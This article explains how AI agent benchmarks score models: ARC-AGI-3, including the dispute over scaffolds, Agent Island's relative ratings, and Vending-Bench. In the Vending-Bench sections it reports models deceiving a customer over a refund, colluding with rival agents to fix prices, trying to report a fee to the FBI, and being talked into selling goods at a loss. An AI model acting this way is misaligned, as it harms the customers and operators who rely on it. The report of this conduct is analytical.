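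If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent takes a actions, the level score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% of the credit, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%. The official test stops the agent at about five times the baseline. In a five-level game, the levels have weights of 1 to 5, so the last counts for a third of the score. A further cap prevents high efficiency on early levels from making up for unfinished ones, and the highest total is 100%.

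Under these rules, an agent that finished only the first of five levels in every game, using twice as many actions as a human, would score 1.7%. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at launch in March 2026, scored 0.50%.

### From 0.5% to the ceiling

Scores hardly changed during the spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July. The September result comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December results come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The scores in the table are for the semi-private games, except those for December, which are from the official leaderboard.

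| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | not reported |

With the Standard scaffold, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

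Squaring the efficiency makes the rise look more sudden. An agent that finishes every level in five times the baseline number of actions scores 4%, while one that takes 1.26 times the baseline scores 63%. But the early models usually didn't finish the levels, so much of the rise reflects new ability.

With the Provider Adapter, the benchmark has saturated in about half a year. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, but the score doesn't measure how many fewer, because credit for efficiency stops just above the human baseline. The foundation could raise that limit, and models may have room to improve beyond the baseline, since even the best first-time players use more actions than someone who already knows a game. With the Standard scaffold, the models' scores still differ widely.

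ARC Prize says its test games "can't be memorized" because they are hidden, but a developer could generate thousands of similar games and train on those. *ARC-AGI-3* treats such practice as overfitting. ARC Prize wants official scores to come only from systems without special preparation, but it can't check how a closed model was trained. The semi-private games also pass through the model developers' servers during testing.

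The competition's fully private games are shared with very few partners, and Faisal reports that the winning solutions can run offline. The best entry, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, so high scores are possible without leaked games. However, competition entries are built for this benchmark, and the official leaderboard is meant to exclude that kind of preparation.

### The dispute over scaffolds

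A scaffold can greatly raise a model's score on the public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists self-reported scores on them from 5.2% to 100%. Zeng and colleagues' scaffold makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far and plan with it. They report 95.35% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13.33% in the official run. Their figure is somewhat inflated because when a game scored below 80, they reran it at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.

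The foundation objects to counting such scores for two reasons. First, anyone can tune a scaffold to public games, as it demonstrated with a program that scores 100% by replaying human solutions. Second, it argues that game-specific scaffolds don't transfer. It hired researchers to build scaffolds using three public games, then tested the scaffolds on the whole public set. With one of these scaffolds, from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

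Those two games are extremes. On the community leaderboard, the Duke team's agent averages 50.2% across the 25 public games. Even if it scored 100% on the three games used in its design, it must have averaged at least 43% on the other 22. If the team had seen only those three games when it built this version, much of the scaffold transferred to the others.

In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI objected to how the official scaffold handled memory. According to The Decoder, the scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI turned on two general settings, one that retains the model's reasoning and one that condenses old context. GPT-5.6 Sol then completed all six levels of a game on which no leading model had passed the first level in official tests. The Decoder quotes ARC Prize's position that a standard setup without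 company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

Noqta reports that François Chollet, who created the benchmark series, later ruled out scaffolds made to solve the benchmark but accepted general settings open to every customer, if the results disclose them. By September, ARC Prize was publishing scores for both setups.

The human players remembered their thoughts between moves, so the Provider Adapter gives a fairer comparison with people. It also resembles how customers can run these models. The Standard scaffold holds more of the setup constant across companies, but it partly measures how well a model takes notes, so its wide spread of scores is weaker evidence of differences in learning than it looks.

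### Agent Island and relative ratings

In a contest between agents, the difficulty comes from the other players. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) describes a game modelled on the television show *Survivor*. Seven models play under anonymous names. In each of five rounds, the remaining players talk privately in pairs, make a pitch to the group and vote one player out. The last two players then make a final pitch, and the five eliminated players choose the winner. A player that betrays others to survive may lose their votes at the end.

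The rating system, a Plackett–Luce model, gives each player i a skill λᵢ and predicts that it wins with probability

P(i wins) = λᵢ / (sum of λ over all players in the game)

Beating strong opponents raises a player's rating more than beating weak ones. Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models. GPT-5.5 had the highest rating, 5.64 (95% interval 3.73 to 7.97), and won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%. A player of average luck and skill would win one game in seven. GPT-5.2 was second with 3.10 and GPT-5.3-Codex third with 2.86.

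GPT-5.5 was clearly the strongest player, but the results did not clearly separate the next two models. After about 250 games each, the probability that GPT-5.2 was the better of the two was only 66%. The ranking doesn't simply follow release dates, since GPT-5.4 finished behind both.

These ratings have no fixed top, because a new model can always beat the current leader. They also have no fixed zero, because the results determine only the ratio between skills. If model A has a skill of 1 and model B a skill of 3, B should win 3/(1 + 3) = 75% of the time in a two-player version of the game. Skills of 10 and 30 give the same prediction.

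A year later, both developers release new versions, and new B beats new A 75% of the time. The ratio of their skills is again 3 to 1, whether both models have improved greatly, stayed the same or got worse. To find out which happened, evaluators have to keep old A in the pool. If new A beats old A 90% of the time, new A's skill is 9 on the old scale and new B's is 27.

The ratings now show progress, but only relative to old A at this game. They don't measure whether any of the models can negotiate a contract. Old A also becomes less useful as a reference over time. New B should beat it in 27 of 28 games, so 100 games would produce only three or four losses from which to estimate the gap. Evaluators would need newer reference models, and each additional comparison between reference models would add error.

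The opponents also matter because, when the two finalists came from different companies, voters were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support one from their own company. The difference was 15.7 points for OpenAI's models and too small to establish for Anthropic's. Since 11 of the 49 models were OpenAI's, the mix of players probably helped the company's ratings a little. This advantage can't easily explain GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.2, which shares it. Murphy notes that the finding casts doubt on the rating model, which assumes a player's skill doesn't depend on who else is playing.

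A model can't memorise a winning sequence of moves against opponents that adapt. But the rules are fixed and the game logs are public, so a developer could train on successful pitches or have models practise against one another. Murphy also accepts that the benchmark could saturate if new models stopped getting better at the game.

### Vending-Bench and scores without a maximum

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from the testing company Andon Labs, simulates a vending machine business. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day for its vending machine, emails suppliers, orders stock and sets prices. A formula calculates how much customers buy from factors such as price, weather and the day of the week. The score is the agent's cash plus the value of its unsold stock.

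Results varied widely between runs of the same model. Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. Its worst run ended with $476, less than the starting balance. In one failed run, the agent misread a delivery schedule, decided that the business had collapsed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI.

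Vending-Bench 2, released in November 2025, lasts one simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest balance at release, $5,478, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with $4,967, while GPT-5.1 had $1,473. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached $8,018. Simulated demand limits earnings, but these models were far below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimated a good strategy could earn.

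Some leading models' scores on the benchmark therefore differed by thousands of dollars, though smaller gaps may be noise. If a model's balance varies between runs with a standard deviation of $1,500, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about $950. The $511 gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 could then easily be luck, while the $3,051 gap between the two Opus models probably isn't. The score has no upper limit, so it can keep rising as models improve, but that doesn't make close models easier to rank. Detecting a true difference of $500 with 80% power would take about 140 runs per model.

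A model could still learn in advance how the simulation works, such as which prices sell best or how suppliers respond to bargaining. A high balance can also come from conduct that a real owner wouldn't want. Andon Labs reported that Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and never paid it. In a version where agents run competing machines, Opus 4.6 persuaded its rivals to fix prices.

### What the scores say about practical work

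Invented games are less prone to contamination because they don't resemble the public code and websites that models train on. That difference also makes it harder to judge from a high score how well an agent would do practical work.

*ARC-AGI-3* argues that the ARC-AGI series has predicted practical progress. Scores on the first version reflected the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, and coding agents built on such models became widely useful over the following year. This evidence rests only on timing, for one or two advances, so it can't establish how much practical ability a given score implies.

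A low score on the games has been a poor guide to practical ability. Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on them when METR had already estimated its 50% time horizon on software tasks at many hours.

Scores have risen more on the games than on practical computer work. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the ARC-AGI-3 score with the Standard scaffold rose by 55 points. On OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a rise from 65.7% to 72.6%. But Astra also cut the time per OSWorld task from 75 minutes to about 40, and ARC-AGI-3 rewards efficiency. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the game results impressive but expected many problems on open-ended real tasks. The OSWorld figures don't test that prediction, because OSWorld tasks also have checkable answers.

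Murphy warns that behaviour in Agent Island, a game with nothing at stake, may not carry over to high-stakes settings.

Vending-Bench looks more like real work, and in 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small real shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The model had made a profit on average in the simulation, but it lost money running the shop. It sold some goods below cost and let employees talk it into discounts, a kind of pressure that the simulation's sales formula didn't include.
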